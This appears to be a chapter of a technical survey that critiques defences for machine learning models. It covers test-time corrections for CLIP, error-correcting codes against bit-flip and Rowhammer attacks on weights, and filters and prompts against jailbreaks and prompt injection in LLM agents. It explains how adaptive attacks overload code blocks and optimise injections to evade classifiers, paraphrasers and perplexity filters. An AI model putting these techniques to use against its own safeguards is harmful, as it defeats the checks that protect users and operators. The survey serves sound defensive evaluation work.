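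Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, estimate a direction for the repair. Their defence makes five altered copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees either way. It computes the shift from the image's embedding to that of each copy, the average shift v, and the score

τ = average over the five copies of cos(shiftᵢ, v).

A score near 1 means that all five shifts point the same way. Rotating an attacked image tends to weaken the perturbation, so the shifts agree, while the shifts of a clean image scatter. If τ is above 0.85, the defence adds 7v to the embedding, and otherwise it leaves the embedding alone. (Su and Balogh print the shift with the opposite sign, which would move the embedding away from the copies; this is presumably a misprint.)

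The evaluation of ATAC used 13 image collections and ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. Average accuracy under attack was 80.9%, compared with 0.1% for plain CLIP and 19.7% for TTC. On clean images, ATAC scored 60.2%. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the attack was less effective than leaving the images unchanged. On the six collections tested with a budget of half the brightness range, accuracy rose further, to 88.7%, although that budget is large enough to turn every image plain grey.

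Su and Balogh recognised the problem and traced it to the attack. PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the right class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. If rotation removed the whole attack shift s, adding 7v would take the embedding back to its original position and another 6s beyond, further towards the right class than the clean image had been. ATAC's accuracy fell to 54.1% when they stopped PGD as soon as CLIP misclassified the image, and to 35.4% when they aimed PGD at a chosen wrong class instead. Neither change required any knowledge of the defence.

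They then built two adaptive attacks that use the altered copies, the threshold of 0.85 and the correction step of 7. Both attacks replace the on-off gate with a steep but smooth function so that gradients can pass through it. The "Avoid" attack tries to fool plain CLIP and keep the gate shut, by maximising the loss on the uncorrected embedding minus τ. The "Lure" attack tries to open the gate and make the repair go wrong, by maximising the loss on the corrected embedding plus τ. Su and Balogh ran similar attacks on TTC. The table shows the accuracy that remained, in per cent:

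| Images | ATAC, PGD | ATAC, Lure | ATAC, Avoid | TTC, PGD | TTC, Lure | TTC, Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Caltech256 | 90.9 | 15.8 | 47.5 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| OxfordPets | 87.5 | 10.8 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| StanfordCars | 70.8 | 4.2 | 18.3 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT | 66.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 13.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| DTD | 76.1 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 11.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
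| Average | 76.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Su and Balogh deserve credit for publishing these results, but their tests are too short to support describing the remaining accuracy as "nontrivial robustness". Each attack ran for only ten steps, with one fixed weight on τ. Compute time is an excuse for short attacks on diffusion purifiers, but not here, since ten steps against ATAC took about 0.65 seconds per image and a thousand would take about a minute. The adaptive figures are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each comes from about 240 images. Su and Balogh also scored the two attacks separately. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds could only lower the 7.2%.

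The losses also have weaknesses. Lure keeps rewarding a higher τ after the gate has opened, which does not help the attacker. Avoid keeps lowering τ after the gate has shut, and its two terms conflict because a larger loss on the correct class makes the shifts agree more. Bryniarski and colleagues had published remedies for this kind of conflict four years earlier. If its optimisation worked, Avoid should be a strong attack, since a closed gate leaves only plain CLIP, which has almost no robustness.

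Even the 7.2% is no better than older methods achieve. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images averages 7.6% accuracy under PGD on the same six collections, though its clean accuracy is much lower than ATAC's. This comparison is fairer than the one between 80.9% and 19.7%, because the fine-tuned version has no repair step that PGD could fail to account for.

When a defence repairs every input, the attacker needs an image that is misclassified after repair. Adding a gate that selects which inputs to repair also lets the attacker use an image that is misclassified without repair, if the gate leaves it unrepaired. The attacker can try both on every image and keep whichever works, but must also get the gate to send the image to the branch it fools. A gate can protect clean accuracy, and it can add robustness if it reliably sends images, including those optimised against it, to the branch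 that they don't fool.

### Attacking the attacked image again

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, correct attacked images by attacking them again. Many attacks stop soon after an image crosses the boundary into a wrong class, so a small change should move it back. Their method lowers the classifier's confidence in its current answer until the answer changes, then returns the new answer. It needs no training, but it relies on a separate detector to pick out the attacked images first.

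The tests covered handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with seven attacks and 1,000 successful adversarial images for each combination. The method recovered the right label for more than 90% of the images in every case. On CIFAR-10, the change that pushed an image back was often less than a hundredth of the size of the original perturbation.

All seven attacks used the default settings of a standard software package and targeted only the classifier. Morimoto and colleagues didn't test an attack on the corrector, or on the detector and corrector together. Their results therefore have the same limitation as the 2018 experiments on sparse images.

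Their own targeted attacks already reveal a weakness. Pushing a misclassified image across the boundary always restores the right answer when there are two classes, but it can lead to another wrong answer when there are more. When a single-step attack aimed at the class the classifier had ranked fifth, the method recovered the right label for only 12% to 17% of the images. Those perturbations were over five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget in the ℓ2 norm. Iterative attacks on the same class made much smaller changes, and the method still recovered about 85% of the CIFAR-10 images. An adaptive attacker would try to place the image where the nearest boundary leads to a third class, but none of these attacks tried this.

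Attackers can also exploit the assumption that every input is adversarial. Morimoto and colleagues combined their corrector with a detector that flags images whose label is easy to change. In one setting, the detector flagged 13.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and the corrector then gave each of them a wrong label. An attacker could move a correctly classified image close to the decision boundary without crossing it. The detector would probably flag the image, and the corrector would then push it into the wrong class. This takes a smaller perturbation than fooling the undefended classifier.

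## Error-correcting codes on stored model weights

The defender knows every bit of the stored weights in advance, whereas an image corrector has to guess the original image. The defender can therefore add check bits that satisfy a code exactly. A decoder that corrects up to t errors per block then repairs any t flipped bits in a block, even if an attacker chose them, but it is not guaranteed to repair t + 1.

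### How a few bits can ruin a model

In a bit-flip attack, the attacker changes bits of a model's stored weights. They may tamper with the model file or exploit a hardware weakness such as Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The changed weights affect how the model processes every later input.

Some bits of a stored weight matter far more than others. Many deployed models store each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, and a flip in position j, counting from 0, changes that integer by 2ʲ. The weight 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit gives 2, and flipping the highest, which sets the sign, gives −125. Developers usually scale the weights so that the largest is close to 127, which means a single flip can turn a negligible weight into one of the largest in magnitude in its layer.

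In the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the sign bit turns a weight w into −w. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, estimated the damage from a standard approximation of the loss. Near the end of training, the loss is almost flat in every direction, so a change of 2w raises it by about

½ · (2w)² · H = 2w²H,

where H is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. If H is similar across a layer, the largest weights make the best targets. The researchers therefore flipped the signs of the largest weights in the first few layers, which takes no data and no run of the model. A refined version runs the model once on random input.

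Two sign flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, by 99.8% on ImageNet. Two sign flips also reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78% to 0% on 50 maths problems, while 27 random sign flips left it at 70%. The accuracy of many of the 48 image classifiers in the study barely changed after up to 100,000 random sign flips, although 16 lost at least half their accuracy.

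If so few weights are critical, a defender might need to protect only those. Galil and colleagues tested this against the search method of Rakin and colleagues, with up to ten flips. Guarding 1% of the weights reduced the average loss of accuracy from 89% to zero on ResNet-18 and from 94% to 1.3% on ResNet-50. MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, still lost 44%, although they write that this protection stops the attack on every model they tried. A code that covers only the most sensitive weights can therefore leave an attacker enough targets among the rest.

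### What happens beyond the limit

When a block has more errors than the code can correct, the decoder may detect the failure or change the block to the wrong codeword. While designing a hardware checker for their defence, SANAI, Rahaman and colleagues measured how often each happens. One of their codes protects 112 data bits with 14 check bits and corrects two errors. With more than two errors, its decoder silently wrote wrong weights in about 47% of blocks. Another code uses 28 check bits and corrects four errors. With five errors, its decoder flagged 96.9% of blocks and miscorrected 3.1%.

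The number of check bits explains most of this difference. Fourteen check bits can give 16,384 results, and 8,002 of them correspond to a pattern of zero, one or two errors. An overloaded block that produces a random result therefore looks repairable about half the time. With 28 check bits, only about 4% of the possible results look repairable.

As with class labels, an attacker can aim the flips at a neighbouring codeword. Galil and colleagues describe a similar attack on DeepNcode, a defence that replaces each weight with a longer codeword. Their attacker doesn't know the list of codewords but can observe the decoded values, and looks for the closest codeword that decodes to a weight of the opposite sign.

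### The average block and the fullest block

The binomial formula gives the chance that random errors at rate p put more than t errors in a block of n bits, where t is the number the code can correct. If p is below f = t/n, this chance is at most exp(−2n(f − p)²), so for fixed p and f it falls exponentially with block length. The stronger of SANAI's two main codes corrects 12 errors per block. If errors affect only each block's 48 data bits, not its check bits, about one block in 300,000 fails at an error rate of 6%.

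On ResNet-18, SANAI applied this code to the top three bits of about 2.2 million weights, which form about 135,000 blocks. A random error rate of 6% flips nearly 390,000 of those bits but ruins less than one block on average. An attacker who can choose the positions needs 13 flips to ruin a block, because the code corrects at most 12 errors per block, however few errors the other blocks have.

The placement of bit flips matters. Suppose a model has 1,000 blocks and the code corrects four errors in each. One attacker knows which bits share a block and puts five flips into each target block. Another makes the same number of flips but can't tell which bits share a block, so the flips land in random blocks.

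| Flips | Blocks ruined if the attacker aims | Chance that any block fails if the flips scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | one in a trillion |
| 10 | 2 | one in 4 billion |
| 100 | 20 | one in 15,000 |
| 400 | 80 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 97% (three or four blocks on average) |

Ten flips average 0.01 errors per block in both cases, but the code almost always corrects the second attacker's flips and fails against the first attacker. Scattering also stops protecting the weights once there are enough flips to overload some block by chance.

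### SANAI's secret layout

SANAI is designed to turn the first kind of attacker into the second. It ranks a model's layers by how much accuracy drops when errors hit each one, and protects only the top few bits of the weights in the most fragile layers. It hides the check bits in the low-order bits of the sturdier layers, called carriers, so the model takes up no extra memory.

In the simplest layout, neighbouring weights share a block. Searched attacks tend to concentrate on a few early layers and overload the blocks there. SANAI instead shuffles the weights of each layer with a secret permutation π and puts weight i into block ⌊π(i)/G⌋, where G is the number of weights per block. For an attacker who makes F flips without knowing π, Rahaman and colleagues prove that the expected number of errors in the fullest of M blocks is of the order

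F/M + log M / log log M.

This gives the rate of growth but not the constant factor, so it doesn't by itself show that the maximum stays below a particular t. The exact probabilities in the table above can show that.

The main test used the gradient-guided search of Rakin and colleagues to choose 500 bits to flip in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. SANAI protected 10% of the weights with a lighter code that corrects up to four errors per block of 24 weights. Without protection, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 10.1%, about the level of guessing. When neighbouring weights were grouped into the same block, 22 blocks had more than four errors, with a maximum of 14, and accuracy was also 10.1%. With the secret layout, the same 500 flips caused at most three errors in any block, and accuracy after correction was 94.9%.

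Some of these accuracy figures look wrong. The unprotected model and the neighbouring layout have identical accuracy on all four combinations of network and CIFAR dataset, including 35.00% for both on ResNet-50. The code should have repaired at least some of the flips in the neighbouring layout, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. The comparison between the two layouts also uses the counts of overloaded blocks, which this possible error doesn't affect.

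The search ignored the code when choosing which bits to flip, so the attack was non-adaptive. Between 76% and 100% of its flips landed on protected weights, and an attacker who knows which layers are protected could target unprotected weights instead. The ImageNet results suggest this would work. After 500 flips, a ResNet-18 with the secret layout had no overloaded blocks, but its accuracy was 1.5% because the attack damaged the unprotected 90% of the weights. Smaller networks also did badly on CIFAR-10. With the stronger code on 10% of the weights, MobileNet-V2 recovered to 64% accuracy and EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 10%.

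### A million flips and six hundred errors

For language models, SANAI puts 12 weights into each block and uses a code that corrects up to 12 errors. Each weight has only one sign bit, so an attack that flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors per block. The decoder corrects all of them, however many blocks the attacker hits, and this guarantee doesn't depend on the secret key.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the defence with AttentionBreaker, an attack that searches language models for sign bits that do damage when flipped. Ten flips cut an unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions from 71% to 27%, where guessing gives 25%. An adaptive variant scored its flips by their effect on the corrected model and flipped 1,174,405 bits in total. The decoder restored every weight exactly, and the model's accuracy returned to 71%.

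The size of that attack is a poor measure of how severely it tested the code. The flips covered the top 2% of the weights in one layer, or about one flip for every four blocks. More importantly, the attack could flip only sign bits in a layer that SANAI protected, where the theorem had already ruled out success. The variant used an adaptive objective, but its choice of bits excluded every way of beating the code.

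The share of weights protected mattered much more. When SANAI protected only 10% or 20% of the weights in the same model, the protected set did not include the attacked layer, and ten flips caused the same damage as with no defence. At 30%, the set included the layer and recovery was exact. Rahaman and colleagues describe no attack that searches the remaining layers for new targets once the most fragile ones are protected.

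The evaluation included a code-aware attacker who knows the block size, the correction limit and the layout. This attacker flips two bits in some weights to fit 13 errors into a block of 12. The target was Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, and the measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The clean model's perplexity was 17.65, and 26 bit flips raised it to 11,935 when the model was undefended. The table shows perplexity after correction.

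| Errors | Neighbouring layout, known to the attacker | Secret layout, no key | Secret layout, attacker has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

Rahaman and colleagues conclude that matching the 26-flip attack takes about 600 errors, 23 times as many. That figure applies only to the layout without a key, and it is probably too high even there. The 26 flips came from a search that minimised their number, and nothing suggests that the 600 errors were minimised in the same way. An attacker could overload the blocks that contain those 26 weights, so that the original flips survive decoding. This takes at most 26 × 13 = 338 errors, and fewer if some of the weights share a block.

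The attacker without the key achieved nothing with up to 1,300 errors. An attacker with the key can aim again, and did more damage than under the neighbouring layout at four of the six error budgets, including the largest. On Llama-3.2-1B, this was true at every budget that allows a comparison. The paper emphasises that each error does less damage than under the neighbouring layout, citing the results at 650 errors. Overall, however, the code is about as easy to overload for someone who steals the key as one with a public layout.

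The decoder detected the code-aware attacks it couldn't repair. A system that won't run with unrepairable blocks avoids wrong answers, but the attacker can still cause an outage.

### Attacks on the check bits

None of these attacks changed the carriers, the layers that hold the check bits. Most of SANAI's tests assume that errors hit the protected layers and leave the carriers clean. That may be reasonable for faults confined to one region of memory, but an attacker who can change protected weights may be able to change the carriers too.

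The sign-bit guarantee is especially sensitive to damaged check bits, because flipping the signs of all 12 weights in a block already reaches the correction limit. Damaging just one of the block's 88 check bits as well brings the total to 13 errors, which exceeds the limit. An attacker without the key can do this by flipping every sign in a layer and scattering errors over the carriers. The huge number of flips required is unrealistic for Rowhammer but easy for someone who can rewrite the model file.

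Rahaman and colleagues tested errors in the carriers, but only random ones. With a 12% bit error rate throughout, ResNet-18 kept 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the secret permutation also scattered the check bits, and 78.8% when it didn't. The unprotected network scored 10.8%. These results are good evidence of reliability on faulty hardware, but they don't cover an attacker who targets check bits.

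The team also devised the adaptive and code-aware attacks itself and re-implemented the published ones. Developers should attack their own defences, and these tests are more informative than many because one of them broke the code. But an outside team would have more reason to look at the unprotected layers and the carriers.

### A code without a fixed limit

In June 2026, Duan and colleagues presented a defence that uses a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, in which each check involves only a few bits. The decoder works through the checks repeatedly until all are satisfied or it stops without success. For such a decoder, there is usually no simple limit t such that it corrects every pattern of up to t errors, and the defence doesn't rely on one. The defence also uses the secret rearrangement of channels and averages the model's answers over small random changes to the weights.

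A test of the code used ProFlip, a published search method, to flip 50 bits in each of six models. The decoder fully repaired 64% to 70% of the damaged blocks, detected damage it couldn't repair in 29% to 36%, and silently produced wrong weights in 0.4% to 0.6%.

The attack was the standard version of ProFlip, with no sign that the attacker knew about the code. It also made only fifty flips. The smallest network has several thousand blocks, so evenly spread flips would put at most one error in each. About a third of the damaged blocks failed, so either the flips clustered or the code often fails on very few errors.

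A separate attack did take the code into account. It concentrated the same 50 flips in a few blocks to stop the decoder from repairing them. Its success rate, the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the damaged model gets wrong, was 34% to 41% with the defence and 71% to 85% without it. When the attacker also tried to infer the secret shuffling, the rate against the defence rose to between 42% and 50%. Duan and colleagues write that the decoder detected most errors in the concentrated attack, but they publish no count of silent failures for it, so the 0.6% figure applies only to an attacker who ignores the code.

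The published success rates are also hard to reconcile with the design. The system is supposed to stop loading a model when it finds a block it can't repair. If a third of damaged blocks are beyond repair and blocks fail independently, a model with ten damaged blocks would load only about 2% of the time. Yet the researchers report how often the attacked models misclassified images, so those models must have run. In real use, such an attack would more likely stop the model from loading.

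The code corrects errors only when the system loads the model. When Duan and colleagues flipped 75 bits of a ResNet-32 after loading, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 70%, compared with 45% for flips in the stored file. They do not claim to defend against attacks on a running model, and Rowhammer attacks are usually of this kind.

### Checksums that don't change

Some defences only detect tampering and restore the weights by other means. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) describes a defence called RADAR, which computes a two-bit signature from a checksum of each group of weights and verifies it while the model runs. Two bits can take only four values, so many different groups of weights have the same signature.

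An attacker who knows the groups can choose changes that cancel, as with the column sums of Lu and colleagues. If a group contains the 8-bit weights 3 and −20, flipping both sign bits lowers the first by 128 and raises the second by 128. The sum and any signature that depends only on it stay the same. Keeping the groups secret makes such pairs harder to find, which is also why SANAI hides its blocks.

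A badly chosen checksum can miss single flips of the most important bit, the sign bit. Rahaman and colleagues built a checker that adds up 16 weights with secret signs and stores whether the rounded result is even or odd. It caught every flip of the second-highest bit but none of the 8,774 sign flips they tried, because a sign flip always changes the sum by an amount that doesn't affect whether the rounded result is even or odd. They therefore preferred a checker based on an ordinary block code, which catches any pattern of up to four flips.

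The secret mask that checker combines with its check bits doesn't stop an attacker from changing the weights and writing matching check bits. In a linear code, the change needed in the check bits depends only on the change to the data. An attacker can therefore flip a set of five or more bits that forms a codeword, and the checker won't detect the change, whatever the mask. A message authentication code, a keyed checksum from cryptography, is designed to prevent such forgeries, but it can't repair errors.

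Even a perfect check of the weights does not protect the software that uses them. Yan and colleagues inverted each of 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a widely used mathematics library, and ran ResNet-50 after each change. Eighty-five of the changes lowered accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or time-outs. An attacker who makes one of these changes by flipping a bit can therefore disrupt the model without altering its weights.

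### Error-correcting memory under Rowhammer

Many servers have error correction built into their memory. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. This works well against isolated faults, but it has the same weakness against Rowhammer as a code on weights, because three or more flips in one word can go undetected.

In 2019, the ECCploit attack used Rowhammer to get past error correction in DDR3 server memory. In 2025, the ECC.fail attack did the same on DDR4 servers. Yan and colleagues also report that a variant of Rowhammer can get past both error correction and the extra refreshing that some memory uses to defend against Rowhammer.

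Graphics cards, which run most large models, are vulnerable to Rowhammer too. GPUHammer, also from 2025, flipped bits in an Nvidia card's memory and reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to under 1% with a single flip. The card's error correction was off, and Nvidia advised customers to switch it on. Error correction repairs single flips like this one, but an attacker who can flip several bits in the same word would be a much harder test.

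## Detecting and repairing text for language models

An error-correcting code works on stored weights because the defender knows every bit in advance. Nobody knows in advance what text a language model will read, since it comes from users, emails and web pages. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

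### Text has no codewords

Developers have built text versions of both the detector and the corrector:

| Defence | Part | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Detector | A classifier or a second language model labels the text as safe or unsafe |
| Perplexity filter | Detector | Flags text that a language model finds very hard to predict |
| Paraphrasing | Corrector | A model rewrites the text, which may destroy carefully tuned wording |
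| Voting over perturbed copies | Corrector | The system changes random characters in several copies, runs the model on each and takes the majority result |
| Removal | Corrector | Rules or a model delete passages that look like injected instructions |
| Correction prompt | Corrector | A model tries to restore a corrupted text before answering it |

Most of these defences use no error-correcting code and have no minimum distance, so "correction" is only an analogy. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because adding "not" reverses an instruction, while two sentences with no words in common can make the same request. An injected instruction may also contain no errors. The same request to forward a file is legitimate if the user types it and an attack if it comes from a stranger's web page. Voting over slightly altered copies of the input resembles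 a repetition code, but every copy contains the same injected sentence, and changing a few characters rarely alters its meaning.

A spelling checker is closer to real decoding, because it has a list of valid words and replaces an unknown word with a nearby one. But "cat" and "car" differ in one letter, so the dictionary's minimum distance is 1, and the checker can miss a single wrong letter.

### A prompt that corrects errors

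Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, gave a language model an error-correction step. They had GPT-4o corrupt sample questions, then showed it each corrupted question paired with its original and had it write an instruction for correcting the errors. A model applies this instruction to each new question before answering it. GPT-4o also writes a second instruction, on how to answer the corrected questions.

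In the main test, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered six sets of arithmetic problems, with an average accuracy of 84.3% on the original questions. The table shows its average accuracy, in per cent, after each of five kinds of corruption. The middle column is for an ordinary prompt that includes worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

| Corruption | Plain question | Worked examples | Correction and guidance |
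|---|---|---|---|
| Letters shuffled or replaced | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words replaced by others that sound the same | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

The method helped most with irrelevant facts, where worked examples didn't help at all. It also beat a standard spelling checker, which treats each word separately. On one set of problems with shuffled letters, the checker lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, while the new method raised it to 95.3%. Newer models had less room to improve. On a set of harder problems, irrelevant facts lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini by about five points on average, and the method recovered about half of that.

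These results show that the method resists noise such as typing mistakes. They aren't evidence that it resists an attacker, although Mu and colleagues call the corrupted questions adversarial examples. GPT-4o produced the corruptions without checking whether they made the defended model answer wrongly, so nobody searched for the most harmful ones. The method also used a separate correction instruction for each of the five kinds of corruption, based on examples of the same kind as the test questions. An attacker could combine several kinds or use a new one.

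An adaptive test would have to attack the correction step and the answering model together, as with image correctors. Here the corrector is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker might get it to leave a harmful passage unchanged, or to follow an instruction in the passage instead of correcting it.

### Deleting injected instructions

Defences against prompt injection need a corrector that deletes text. *PISanitizer* (2025) calls this prompt sanitisation and defines it as removing injected text before the model reads it. One design, described in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), gives a second model the user's request and the text a tool returned, and asks it to remove any instructions unrelated to the request.

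*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested a simple filter that drops sentences and paragraphs containing phrases typical of injections. Averaged over six models and 17 preset kinds of injection, the filter reduced the rate at which models followed the injection from 87.7% to 12.6%, and it kept all of the clean text. The test was non-adaptive, though, and an attacker who knows which phrases the filter looks for can avoid them.

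### Eight defences for agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks designed for each of eight defences, which bypassed each defence more than half of the time. Three of the defences were detectors: a trained classifier, a language model asked for a yes or no, and a perplexity filter. Four changed the input by warning the model, marking off the outside text, repeating the user's request after it, or paraphrasing it. The eighth was extra training on failed attacks.

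They ran 100 test cases on two agents built on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker could edit only the outside text but had white-box access to the agent and the defence. Without a defence, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent.

To get past a detector, the attack optimised each injection both to control the agent and to look harmless. Against the trained classifier, it alternated between these two goals at each step. The classifier caught 61% of the plain injections on each agent, but 1% of the optimised ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

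The attack on paraphrasing had two parts. The first steered the agent, and the second made the paraphraser reproduce the first unchanged. For paraphrasing and the perplexity filter, Zhan and colleagues also ran an attack that they had optimised against the undefended agent. The table compares the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Optimised against the defence |
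|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24 | 76 |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22 | 61 |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53 | 79 |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8 | 54 |

A tester who ran only the first attack on the Llama agent could have reported that paraphrasing stops 92% of optimised attacks. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone and acknowledge that combined defences might be stronger and that attackers often lack white-box access.

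### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Seven months later, Nasr and colleagues showed that the problem was not confined to small models or to agents. Their paper also appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work. All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and using them to write new ones. They differ in how the proposals arise:

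- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose replacements for individual tokens, the small pieces into which a model splits text. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores of its own attempts.
- Search keeps a pool of past attempts, which a language model rewrites. Another model comments on each result and scores it from 1 to 10. The search could try up to 800 texts per case.
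- Human red-teaming relies on people. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Name | Idea | Best automated success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Mark off text by source | above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeat the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Add wording optimised to block harmful requests | 98% |
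| Training | Circuit Breakers | Train against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Train against known injections | every case tested |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Train against known injections | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 90% or more |
| Filter | PIGuard | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Check whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | every case tested |
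| Secret knowledge | MELON | Run the agent again with a neutral task and compare its actions | 95% |

Earlier tests gave very different figures. The reported attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 2% on a fixed set of injections. Fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Their tests included some optimised attacks, so trying an existing attack algorithm was not enough to reveal the defence's weaknesses.

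The scores that guide an automated attack can be misleading. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat one string many times, which raised its score without showing anything useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### What the filters cost

Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a Google product whose design is not public. In the search attack, the attacker could see both the filter's decision and its confidence score. The table shows results for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 80 attack cases from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks:

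| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PromptGuard interfered little with ordinary tasks but also did little to stop the fixed attack. As with image detectors, a fair comparison would need the same false-positive rate for every filter.

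Many of the successful injections read like routine office procedures and did not openly tell the model to ignore its user. A filter sensitive enough to catch them will also catch a lot of ordinary business email.

The fixed test was uninformative for GPT-5 Mini because the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly. The search succeeded on 75% of cases without a defence and on 49% with PIGuard.

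Human participants and the search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The contest pooled many people's attempts, but the search had only one run per scenario. The best single participant who tried all 29 is a fairer comparison, and succeeded on 75%.

### From one attempt to fifteen

Many tests give the attacker a single attempt. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing code or summarising a meeting. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each time. The team ran 945 of these contests and then counted how many the attacker had won by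 each round:

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The abstract on the ICML website gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The rate was still rising when the contests ended, so the figure in the last row is not an upper limit.

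Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. If every round had the same 0.3% chance of success as the first, attackers would succeed within 15 rounds less than 5% of the time. Jain and colleagues tested this directly on three scenarios, allowing 15 attempts whether or not attackers could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers who could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none.

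The team then replayed the winning message sequences unchanged. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different model. A developer who tests a new model on attacks collected from an older one will therefore see far fewer successes than an attacker who works on the new model directly.

As a simple defence, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Attackers' success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but the rate at which models leaked a previous user's password did not change.

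### Limits on attempts

Defenders can object that real attackers don't get hundreds of attempts. Limits do help, as the rounds in the table show, but how much depends on the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested this at Google DeepMind in November. Sixteen agents worked on each injection, sharing notes and their best attempts. Their goal was to make the defending model use one particular tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. The table shows how many of 100 scenarios each model withstood, with no filters around it:

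| Defending model | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The weaker attacker never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, so a tester using only that attacker would have measured a success rate of zero. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. A limit of 150 attempts would have blocked most of those successes, but it would have done little to protect the other models.

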